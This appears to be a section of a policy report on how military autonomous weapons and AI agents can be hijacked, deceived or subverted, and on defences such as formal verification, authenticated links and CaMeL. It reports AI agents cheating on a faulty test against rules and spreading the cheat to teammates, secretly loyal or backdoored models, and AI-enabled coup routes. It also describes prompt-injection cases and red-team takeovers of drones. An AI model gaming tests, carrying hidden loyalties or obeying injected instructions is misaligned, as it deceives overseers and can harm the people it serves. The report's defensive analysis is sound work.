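To catch a turned machine, an operator first needs information that is independent of it. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. An operator with separate evidence, such as readings from a sensor that shares no data or software with the machine, might miss 10% of the errors, so five wrong targets would get through, or 0.5% of the total. An operator who sees only what the machine shows might miss 80%, so 40 would get through, or 4%.

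These rates are invented, but if the checkers each reviewed about 340 targets a day, the pace of the American strikes on Iran, the first would let through fewer than two wrong targets a day and the second almost 14.

These calculations are too optimistic when there is an attacker, because they treat the machine's errors as accidents. A checker who catches 90% of ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer of those an attacker has designed to look right, and none if the attacker controls everything the checker sees. The attacker can also leave the machine correct about every other target, so that the operator keeps trusting it.

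The operator needs time to consult the other source, and supervising several machines leaves less time for each. Singer reports that controlling two drones instead of one reduced operators' performance by an average of 50%. But if the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen had been correct, waiting to check it could have killed them.

The operator must also have the authority to stop the machine. During the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried nuclear torpedoes and had been out of contact with its command for two days. Leys recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* how the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, judged that the Americans were not attacking and refused his consent, which Soviet rules required for a launch.

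The Patriot crew had authority too, but using it would have meant going against both the computer and their training. Singer calls this kind of authority a veto that people were unwilling to use, a description that fits the Patriot crew better than the crew of the Vincennes.

Finally, the operator must be able to stop the machine even after an attack, and must know what each control does, as the order that led to the firing on the F/A-18 showed. Scharre points out that the crews of today's automatic defensive weapons are on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon, so they have wired connections and can physically disable it. Someone supervising a distant drone has to stop it through software, and the attack that turned the drone may also have disabled the stop command.

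## What happens when one attack turns many machines?

An operator who fails to notice that one machine has been turned loses, at worst, control of that machine's weapons. The loss can be far larger if the same attack works on every machine of the type. Scharre notes that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake, but copies of a program can. He therefore advises armed forces to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type could do if they failed together.

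Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many supposedly separate systems fail together. This can happen without an enemy attack. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the International Date Line. No test had shown what the software would do there.

### A thousand soldiers and a thousand drones

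Suppose an army has 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of being turned by the enemy in a given year, whatever happens to the others. The army loses ten soldiers in an average year, and the chance of losing more than 30 is less than one in ten million.

Suppose another army has 1,000 identical drones, and there is a 1% chance each year that the enemy exploits a flaw they all share. The average loss is again ten drones a year (1% of 1,000), but the army loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and the whole fleet in the other.

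A third army buys five independent designs, 200 drones of each, and each design has its own 1% chance of falling to the enemy. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The chance that all five do is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

| Force of 1,000 | Average loss | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing 400 or more | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | Over 99.99% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
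| Drones, one design | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Drones, five designs | 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% | One in ten billion |

Whether the third army is safer than the second depends on how many drones the attacker needs. Having five designs makes the army much safer against an enemy who has to turn most of the fleet, but it makes an attacker who needs only one drone, perhaps to provoke a war, almost five times as likely to succeed.

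The one-in-ten-billion figure also holds only if the designs have nothing in common. Drones from five makers may well contain the same navigation receiver or start from the same public vision model. If half of each design's 1% risk came from a part that all five shared, the chance of losing all five would be about one in 200.

The Fukushima nuclear plant shows how such a calculation can go wrong when one event causes many failures at once. Its designers had prepared for earthquakes, power cuts and floods of up to 30 feet. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators.

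The table exaggerates the difference between soldiers and drones. Soldiers who endure the same bombing and hunger may give up together, as much of the Iraqi army did in 1991. And an attacker who exploits a shared flaw won't take over all 1,000 drones at once, because some will be switched off, out of range or running an older version. But an army that buys a single design still risks losing many drones at once, and its average losses will not reveal that risk.

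### Cheating that spreads between agents

An attacker may not have to reach every machine if the machines pass the problem on to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed some tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade agents to get round a test and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Some cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test required.

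When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw the cheat also cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% after three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

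This differs considerably from an enemy turning a military network. Nobody was attacking, and the cheat helped each agent do what it was already trying to do, which no honest program could achieve. An order to strike friendly troops would not help a planning agent finish its job. The cheating in the networks also stopped when the agents moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

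The shared record does carry over. An enemy who corrupts one agent's entry may influence every agent that reads it, and an automatic "approved" label could make the entry more persuasive. Claude's result suggests that using a mix of models might slow the spread, but the experiments do not test this because all the agents in Vaid's networks ran on the same OpenAI model.

### When a fleet turns in battle

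Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons fire on their own side. The damage depends on how long each weapon stays active and how many shots it has. He compares radar-hunting weapons, supposing they all share a fault that makes them mistake friendly radars for hostile ones.

The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has already chosen, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong one. The Israeli Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a friendly radar, but it can destroy only one because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with several missiles, which Scharre describes as hypothetical, could keep firing until it had none left. A hundred faulty Harpies could therefore hit at most 100 friendly radars, while a hundred drones with four missiles each could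 hit up to 400. The owner can stop launching Harpies after the first mistake, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

An attacker may be satisfied if the fleet stops, which takes much less control than turning it against its owner. Even a weapon that ignores its operator without firing is a nuisance. Scharre, who credits the point to John Borrie of the UN's disarmament research institute, likens such a weapon to a mad guard dog. The owner's troops would have to keep away from it.

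*AI Integrity* (2026) predicts that states will sabotage one another's military AI as weapons come to depend on it. It adds that monitoring and testing can fairly easily detect sabotage that only makes a system perform worse. A backdoor would therefore be better suited to an attack on a whole fleet.

There are good practical reasons to doubt that anyone will turn a fleet this way. The attacker has to reach most of the machines quickly and make them attack the wrong side, which is much harder than making them crash. The first use also reveals the method. If it works on only 20 of 1,000 drones, the owner can ground the rest and look for the flaw. A sensible enemy would therefore save such an attack for a moment when a few hours of confusion could decide the battle. This makes these attacks rare, but it also means that having seen none is weak evidence that a fleet is secure.

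Jamming and spoofing in Ukraine already disable or misdirect dozens of drones in a night, but that is not the same as turning a fleet's weapons on its owner. The friendly-fire cases in Scharre's paper, such as the Patriot shootings of 2003, were accidents, and the paper gives no example of an enemy deliberately causing one.

### Tricking a weapon into firing first

One weapon may be enough to start a war. Leys imagines Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school instead of firing rockets from it. An Israeli Harpy detects the radar and dives, so Israel strikes a school without Hamas having fired a shot.

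This is behavioural manipulation, because the Harpy did what its maker designed it to do and attacked a radar. A third party could use the same method against two states that both wanted peace.

An attacker might also prolong a war by cutting off a weapon's communications. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because neither side knew that their governments had signed a peace treaty. Leys describes a modern equivalent, an underwater mine that launches a torpedo when it detects an enemy vessel. If the mine loses contact before a ceasefire, it may sink a warship afterwards, so someone who wanted peace talks to fail would only have to block news of the ceasefire from reaching it.

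Scharre's paper, written four years before the Harpy story, contains a serious objection to it. A Harpy cannot come back, so states don't send it on patrol and launch it only when they have decided to destroy something. A state that does so has probably accepted that it is at war, and a trick can then change what the Harpy hits but not who started the fighting. The scenario works better with a reusable armed drone patrolling a tense border. Scharre thinks states might well prefer such drones in a crisis, because they put no pilot at risk and could defend themselves if an enemy jammed their links.

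People are also easy to provoke. Leys cites an account of the 2014 Gaza war in which Hamas fired rockets from schools and hospitals to draw Israeli fire, and human commanders had to decide how to respond. Machines are more predictable and faster. Two rival machines might exchange fire several times before either government knew about the first shot. Stock exchanges automatically paused trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but as Scharre notes, nobody can call a time-out in a war.

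Leys proposes that drone swarms in a crisis hold fire until they are hit, unless people are in danger. Losing a few drones out of a hundred is better than starting a war by mistake. The exception is necessary, but a manipulator could exploit it by staging a threat to people.

When Leys wrote in 2020, there was no known case of rival autonomous weapons triggering each other. The stray Ukrainian drones that hit Baltic countries in 2026 show that a misdirected weapon can cause a political crisis between friendly countries. The incidents are not clear examples of a staged first strike, because the evidence that Russia aimed the drones is weak and the governments involved understood fairly quickly what had probably happened.

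### Who answers for a hijacked weapon?

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first in self-defence. Leys accepts a widely used test from a nineteenth-century dispute over a ship, the *Caroline*. Under this test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. A pilot who finds an enemy missile locked on to the aircraft could meet it.

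A state whose Harpy struck the school would have trouble doing so, because it has to prove the facts, and the strike destroys the Harpy's record of them unless another unit has a copy. Leys suggests that weapons should send their data home before they fire, which would help only where the link works.

Proof that a weapon was deceived might not excuse the state that used it. The International Court of Justice has held that force in self-defence must be necessary to respond to an armed attack. If there was no attack, an honest belief in one does not make the force necessary. A state should therefore expect to be held responsible for an autonomous weapon that fires by mistake.

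A hijacking gives the state that owns the weapon another argument, that it did not use force because somebody else controlled the weapon. Leys doesn't decide whether this is correct, but predicts that states will have every reason to say it. The argument seems strong after a takeover, in which the attacker chose the target, but much weaker after a deception like the one at the school, where the weapon followed its owner's settings. Courts should also not accept it too easily. A state keeps the computer records itself, so it could order an attack, blame a hacker and then produce records to support its story.

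The hijacker is the obvious party to blame, but the victims first have to find out who it was. Some lawyers would hold the manufacturer liable for a defective product. Leys also discusses a proposal by the law professor Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which the state would pay compensation without accepting moral blame. The victims would then get money while investigators were still working out who was responsible.

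The country that the weapon hit may not even have a legal right to shoot back. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the Court held that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack, but that supplying weapons to such bands is not. Leys asks whether an autonomous weapon that fires without a human order is more like an armed band or a supplied weapon. On a literal reading of the ruling, it is only a weapon, and its victim has no right of self-defence. That would be absurd after a raid by hundreds of drones, and Leys allows that judges might look at the damage instead.

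Uncertainty about blame can help leaders who want to avoid a war. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer had done it by mistake. A leader could similarly blame a hacker, real or not, which could let both governments back down without looking weak.

### Seizing an army from inside

The state owns its autonomous weapons, so a president or general who uses them to overthrow the constitution is also turning them against their owner. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might do this. Plotters have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to take part, but they might need very few people if machines replaced enough of those soldiers.

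In the simplest case, a government builds its military machines to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The head of state then gives an illegal order, and the machines carry it out without anyone having hacked them. Forethought thinks a government could build machines this way without bad intent, because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and a country that fears war may not wait for better rules.

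Secret loyalty is closer to ordinary subversion. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company, who already has a supplier's access. If the company's AI systems did most of its research, he could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. The original tampering might be several generations old by the time an army inspected the finished weapon.

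Plotters could also hack machines that the army already has. Forethought's argument for this route depends on common-mode failure. If one company's AI is far better than the rest at designing weapons, it may design most of them and reuse much of the same software. Plotters would then need only a few flaws to disable part of the force and seize another part. In the report's remaining military route, a company or an official secretly builds a new robot army instead of turning existing machines.

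The plotters would not need the whole force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station, announce that they have already won and hope that nobody contradicts them. If Singh is right, each soldier in a coup watches what the others do, unlike the independent soldiers in the table, and a whole army can change sides in an afternoon.

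Davidson suggests that a plotter might need secret control of only 10% of the machines, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This matters for the usual advice, which Forethought shares, to buy military AI from several suppliers. Each of the five designs in the earlier example makes up 20% of the fleet, so control of any one would be enough. Buying five designs instead of one would raise the plotter's chance from 1% to 4.9%, unless the other machines, or the people in charge of them, were ready to resist. A rule to hold fire when the situation is unclear, though sensible in battle, helps whoever moves first in a coup.

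The main reason for doubt is that so much has to be in place first. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and most of the routes it describes also need machines that can fully replace soldiers and are widely used. It concedes that AI in 2025 was far from this, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed would have been very difficult then. Military coups are also rarely even attempted in mature democracies. As long as the machines depend on people to arm, fuel and repair them, those people can refuse to do it.

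The assumption about hacking has become easier to accept since the report came out, because Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The assumption about soldiers is no easier to accept, because the armies in Ukraine use large numbers of drones but still depend on people for almost everything else.

Forethought's coup scenarios are all hypothetical, and it cites no actual coup carried out with military AI. Lamerton and Roger (2026) did create secret loyalties in the laboratory, as described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained small models to push users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and auditors who could only question the models from outside rarely detected the loyalty. A coup would need a more flexible loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes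 a loyalty with a fixed trigger and a fixed action from one that leaves the model to judge when to act and what to do. A weapon that had to recognise the right day for a coup, and pass every inspection until then, would need a loyalty close to the second kind.

The nearest case outside the laboratory is much milder. Kwon and colleagues report that a widely used model regularly looked up one individual's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a released model can favour one person, but not that anyone planned it or tried to hide it.

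## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The strongest defence is backed by mathematical proof, but it covers only part of a weapon's attack surface. Most other defences are backed by tests, and a successful test shows only that the attackers in that test failed.

### Software with a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its written specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, including those only an attacker would think of, while testing tries only some.

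DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this on aircraft in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that it began with a red team of professional hackers, who had six weeks and the full source code. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then controlled the quadcopter themselves.

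Engineers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code is memory-safe, which rules out buffer overflows, and that it drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved that any valid command that reaches the quadcopter will eventually reach the program that controls its motors. The red team had another six weeks with full access to the code and failed to break in.

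Few real weapons can have all their software rewritten, so the next phase tested isolation. The engineers used seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). They put the security-critical code in one compartment and ordinary, unverified camera software in another. This time they gave the red team full control of the camera compartment. The attackers destroyed the camera software in mid-flight but could not escape the compartment or disrupt the flight.

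Boeing applied the same design to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two people. In 2013 the red team could crash the original version or send it anywhere. The redesigned helicopter flew in Arizona in February 2017 with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its main mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

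These tests were unusually demanding because the attackers knew everything about the design and started from inside the system. The accounts come from people who ran the programme or built seL4, but DARPA reports that outside hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, also failed to hack the quadcopter.

The proofs have limits. HACMS left out jamming and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Nobody proved that the whole helicopter was secure, and only an informal argument linked the kernel's proofs to the aircraft's security. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further assumptions, including that about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct and that devices able to write directly to memory do not misbehave.

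A proof also covers only what the specification describes. Verified software can confirm that a command came from someone with the right key, but not that the command is sensible, that a satellite signal is genuine or that the vehicle in a picture is a tank. The drone in the Texas spoofing test would probably have dropped just as fast with verified software, because its autopilot was working as designed.

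### The price of proof

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. Designing and writing it took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more, plus nine spent on research and tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. The cost in speed was small. Passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel, or about 10% more.

AI is making proofs much faster to write. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel from MIT, in 102 days. They found 11 bugs, some of which would have crashed the kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification, and Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because it was so much harder than writing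 code and proof together.

This does not make proof available to everyone. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are operating system specialists who planned the approach in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They also did not prove that one program cannot leak data to another. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) reports that the company's engineers finished that proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors in August.

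*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that AI fees for a proof the size of seL4's would be roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million. At an assumed $200,000 a year, 11 person-years of expert work would cost $2.2 million. On these figures AI saves more time than money, though the fee estimate comes from researchers presenting a cheaper method.

Armed forces have been slow to adopt the technique. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) recounts that in July 2024 the US Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, walked up to one of the Army's autonomous test helicopters and first asked how to stop somebody hacking such machines and using them against the United States. DARPA's director told her about HACMS, which had flown its protected helicopter seven years earlier.

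Shull (2026), a Pentagon official, argues in the presentation *Provable Security* that a shortage of experts, a lack of clear policy and a belief that proofs cost too much have limited their use. Shull proposes five levels, so that programmes can start cheaply. The first requires only an automatically produced map of the software, and the second requires a description of every valid input at every interface. The third requires memory safety, and the fifth requires full proofs against a defined threat.

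The Pentagon is still measuring how much money, time and expertise this takes on weapons already in use. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes joint projects with each military service, lasting about 24 months each, that will record these requirements. The first of four demonstrations is on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. In a simulation, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for a team of surveillance drones inside an seL4 compartment, which suggests that newer autonomy software can be isolated without being rewritten.

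Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of these methods could remove 80% to 90% of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA has promoted the methods for over a decade, so the figure needs independent support. Even if it is right, a weapon that starts with 50 usable flaws would still have five to ten, and an attacker may need only one.

### Authenticated links

The quadcopter's rule about credentials relies on cryptography. In a common arrangement, the operator and the drone share a secret key, a long random number. The operator's equipment calculates a short tag from the command and the key, then sends the tag with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the two tags differ. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion, of being correct.

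An enemy could still record a genuine "return to base" message and send it again later. To prevent this, each command carries a number that also goes into the calculation, and the drone rejects any number it has already seen.

Authentication stops forged commands but not jamming, and it fails if the enemy obtains the key or breaks into the control station. If every drone has its own key, an enemy who recovers one from a wreck can't use it against other drones. The HACMS engineers also kept the keys in a small isolated component whose memory no other program could read.

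The calculation takes very little computing power. The expense comes from replacing old radios and getting the right keys to the right units in wartime. A missing key can also lock out the owner. Fisher and colleagues suspected that the quadcopter's maker had cared more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out.

### Navigation that resists spoofing

Navigation has no equally strong protection. Some satellites now sign their civil signals, which prevents a forger from inventing a message. The forger can still record a genuine message and mislead a receiver by rebroadcasting it with a delay.

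Antennas with several elements can also protect against spoofing by reducing their sensitivity in the direction of the spoofer. This works because a spoofer's signals usually arrive from one direction, while genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky. Russia's Kometa antennas, which Ukrainian engineers have been trying to defeat, use this method.

A drone can also compare its satellite position with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and needs no outside signal. The difficulty is that a small constant error in the sensor produces a growing error in position:

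position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

After five minutes, a position estimate from a cheap sensor with an error of 0.01 metres per second squared would be wrong by 450 metres, and one from a sensor ten times more accurate by 45 metres. A spoofer that shifts the drone's apparent position by 3 metres per second would create a 900-metre discrepancy over the same period, which either sensor could reveal. At 1 metre per second, the discrepancy would be 300 metres, which only the better sensor would expose because it is smaller than the cheap sensor's error.

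The better sensor therefore forces the attacker to move the drone more slowly, but it costs more, which matters for a drone its owner expects to lose. On flights lasting hours, even good sensors drift, so the drone needs another reference, such as a camera that matches the ground to a stored map, though an enemy can try to deceive the camera too.

### Keeping orders apart from documents

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that separates a language-model agent's orders from the material it reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Suppose an officer asks an agent to summarise forty captured documents and send the summary to brigade headquarters.

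1. A first language model, called the privileged model, reads the officer's request but never sees the documents. It writes a short program that fetches the documents, has them summarised and sends the result to brigade.
2. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the documents and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot send, delete or order anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
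4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks those labels against the owner's rules and allows or blocks the action. For example, a rule might block sending anything taken from a secret file to an outside address.

The program is finished before any model reads the captured inventory, so a line hidden in the inventory cannot make the agent send a message elsewhere. This protection does not depend on a model recognising the trick. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and performed comparably on ordinary tasks.

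The guarantee can fail when agents give work to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted everything the coordinator sent, including a hidden instruction from the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

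Their remedy gives agents one channel for orders and another for data, and keeps anything from a document or database out of the orders channel. They tested it with 949 attack cases on each of five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
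| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no protection, although skilled people have beaten every leading model in larger competitions. The attacks in this test were evidently too weak to challenge the newest models, so CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than its results here.

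CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, or by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels reduced the share for those two models by less than one further point. CaMeL reduces performance partly because the privileged model must plan the work before reading any of the material. This would particularly hurt intelligence analysis, where one document often determines which to look for next.

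CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the documents are true. The quarantined model may still follow a hidden instruction to leave a village out of its summary, and the officer would receive the incomplete summary through an approved channel. Planted text can also influence choices the plan already contains. If the plan sends a drone whenever a report mentions tanks, a forged report about tanks will cause it to send one.

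Nikolaou and colleagues, two of whom work at Norway's defence research institute, point out another weakness, which is that CaMeL checks one action at a time while the program is running. If a rule requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL detects a missing approval only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after hours of work. Their addition to CaMeL checks every path through the plan before it starts and shows the planner any path that breaks a rule. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to simplify loops. An armed force could write the same kind of rule to require a person's approval before any strike.

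### Hardening trained models

Adversarial training can make an image model more resistant to evasion attacks. For each training picture, the program calculates the small change that would most increase the model's error, applies it and trains the model on the altered picture with the correct label. If finding each change takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation. The model usually does somewhat worse on ordinary pictures, and it learns to resist only the kinds of change used in training, so training against faint noise may do little against a pattern printed on an umbrella.

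Certified robustness guarantees that an attacker can't change a classifier's answer, but only if the changes to the input stay below a set size. The linear classifier described earlier had 10,000 inputs with weights averaging 0.05 in absolute value, for a total of 500. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 500 × ε. A picture that scores +3 will therefore still be classified as a "tank" as long as ε is below 0.006, or 0.6% of the brightness range.

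Deep networks rarely allow such a simple calculation. One widely studied method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the copies would get that answer, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. R measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58. A patch that covers 500 pixels and shifts each by 0.2 has a size of 4.5, nearly eight times the largest change the guarantee covers. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and a drone would have to run the model hundreds of times on each picture.

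DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which began around 2020, worked on such defences and produced public tools for attacking and testing models, but it did not produce a model that withstands every attack. Mills and colleagues describe DARPA's newer SABER programme, which sends red teams against emerging military AI systems. DARPA appears not to have published how any particular weapon performed.

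Formal verification does not yet fill this gap. It can show that the code running a neural network is free of certain bugs, but nobody has written a complete mathematical specification of what a tank looks like. Mills and colleagues, who strongly support formal methods, concede that these methods are not a complete solution and that large neural networks give enemies new ways to attack.

### Limiting the harm

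Some attacks will get through, so the owner should also restrict what a compromised machine can do. In its last phase, HACMS gave the helicopter a verified geofence, a separate program that overrides the others if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. The engineers then simulated a disloyal mechanic who loaded malicious software and a camera that arrived with malicious software installed. Neither attack could send the helicopter out of its area.

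A geofence does not protect anyone inside the permitted area, and it depends on accurate navigation. If it relies on satellite navigation, a spoofer may be able to move the aircraft across the boundary while the program calculates that it is still inside.

Orders can also have time limits. If permission to attack expires after 24 hours, a sea mine that doesn't receive word of a ceasefire stays dangerous for at most a day. But the enemy can then make weapons useless by blocking renewals. The weapon also needs its own clock, because many receivers take the time from satellite signals, and a spoofer may be able to change that time.

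An owner will also want a way to stop a machine remotely, but attackers can target the shutdown channel too. How well this defence works depends largely on what the machine does when it receives no signal.

| With no signal, the machine | Enemy jams the link | Enemy can forge commands |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | The owner cannot stop it | A false order can stop it |
| Stops | It stops | False permission can keep it going |

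No single response to lost contact suits every weapon. A drone that stops whenever it loses contact gives up the main advantage of autonomy, which is being able to operate under jamming. As a compromise, the drone can stop attacking but keep flying, then return home. Even that can fail if the drone relies on a false position to navigate.

The owner can make it harder for an enemy to order an attack than to order a stop. Suppose two officers hold separate keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being in enemy hands. If an attack needs both keys but either one can stop the machine, the enemy has a 0.01% chance of being able to order an attack and about a 2% chance of being able to stop the machine. This trade-off is worthwhile when hitting the wrong people is far worse than losing a mission. The stop command also needs its own protected compartment, because an enemy who takes over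 the machine may otherwise disable the command too.

Buying from varied suppliers limits how many machines one flaw can affect. Two companies are building the US Air Force's first drone wingmen, and six others will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a September competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). But the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how many parts their products share. Each extra design also needs its own spare parts, training and security fixes.

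### What the rules require

The most specific American rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt, and calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or seek further input from its operator, so its permission to attack in effect expires. The directive sets no pass mark, such as how many weeks a weapon must withstand attacks by a red team.

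In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also told the Pentagon to write a security policy for its AI and a security framework for companies that supply it. In its report on the bill, which Shull quotes, the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the defence secretary to plan how to move DARPA's formal methods into ordinary use, an instruction that carries political weight but is not law.

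ARI wants Congress to require evidence of robustness before the Pentagon awards a contract, when the design can still change. This would address the problem better than ARI's other main proposal, which would give a person at least five seconds to consider a lethal attack. Five seconds may prevent a reflexive click, but it is hardly enough to find and consult a source the attacker does not control.

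In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about how people might use their models as weapons. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Michael was concerned about models with hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. His remarks created no legal duty, and they concerned the misuse of models more than attacks on the military's own models.

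NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for security testing and the ability to switch off AI that misbehaves, but each member decides what counts as enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found in 2025 that no binding standards governed how countries design, validate or deploy military AI.

That may change slowly. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

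In 2019, governments at the Geneva talks adopted guiding principles under which states developing or buying such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. The principles do not require these safeguards or set a test that a weapon must pass. Most of the debate since then has been about definitions and human control, so it is uncertain whether the new rules will go further on security.
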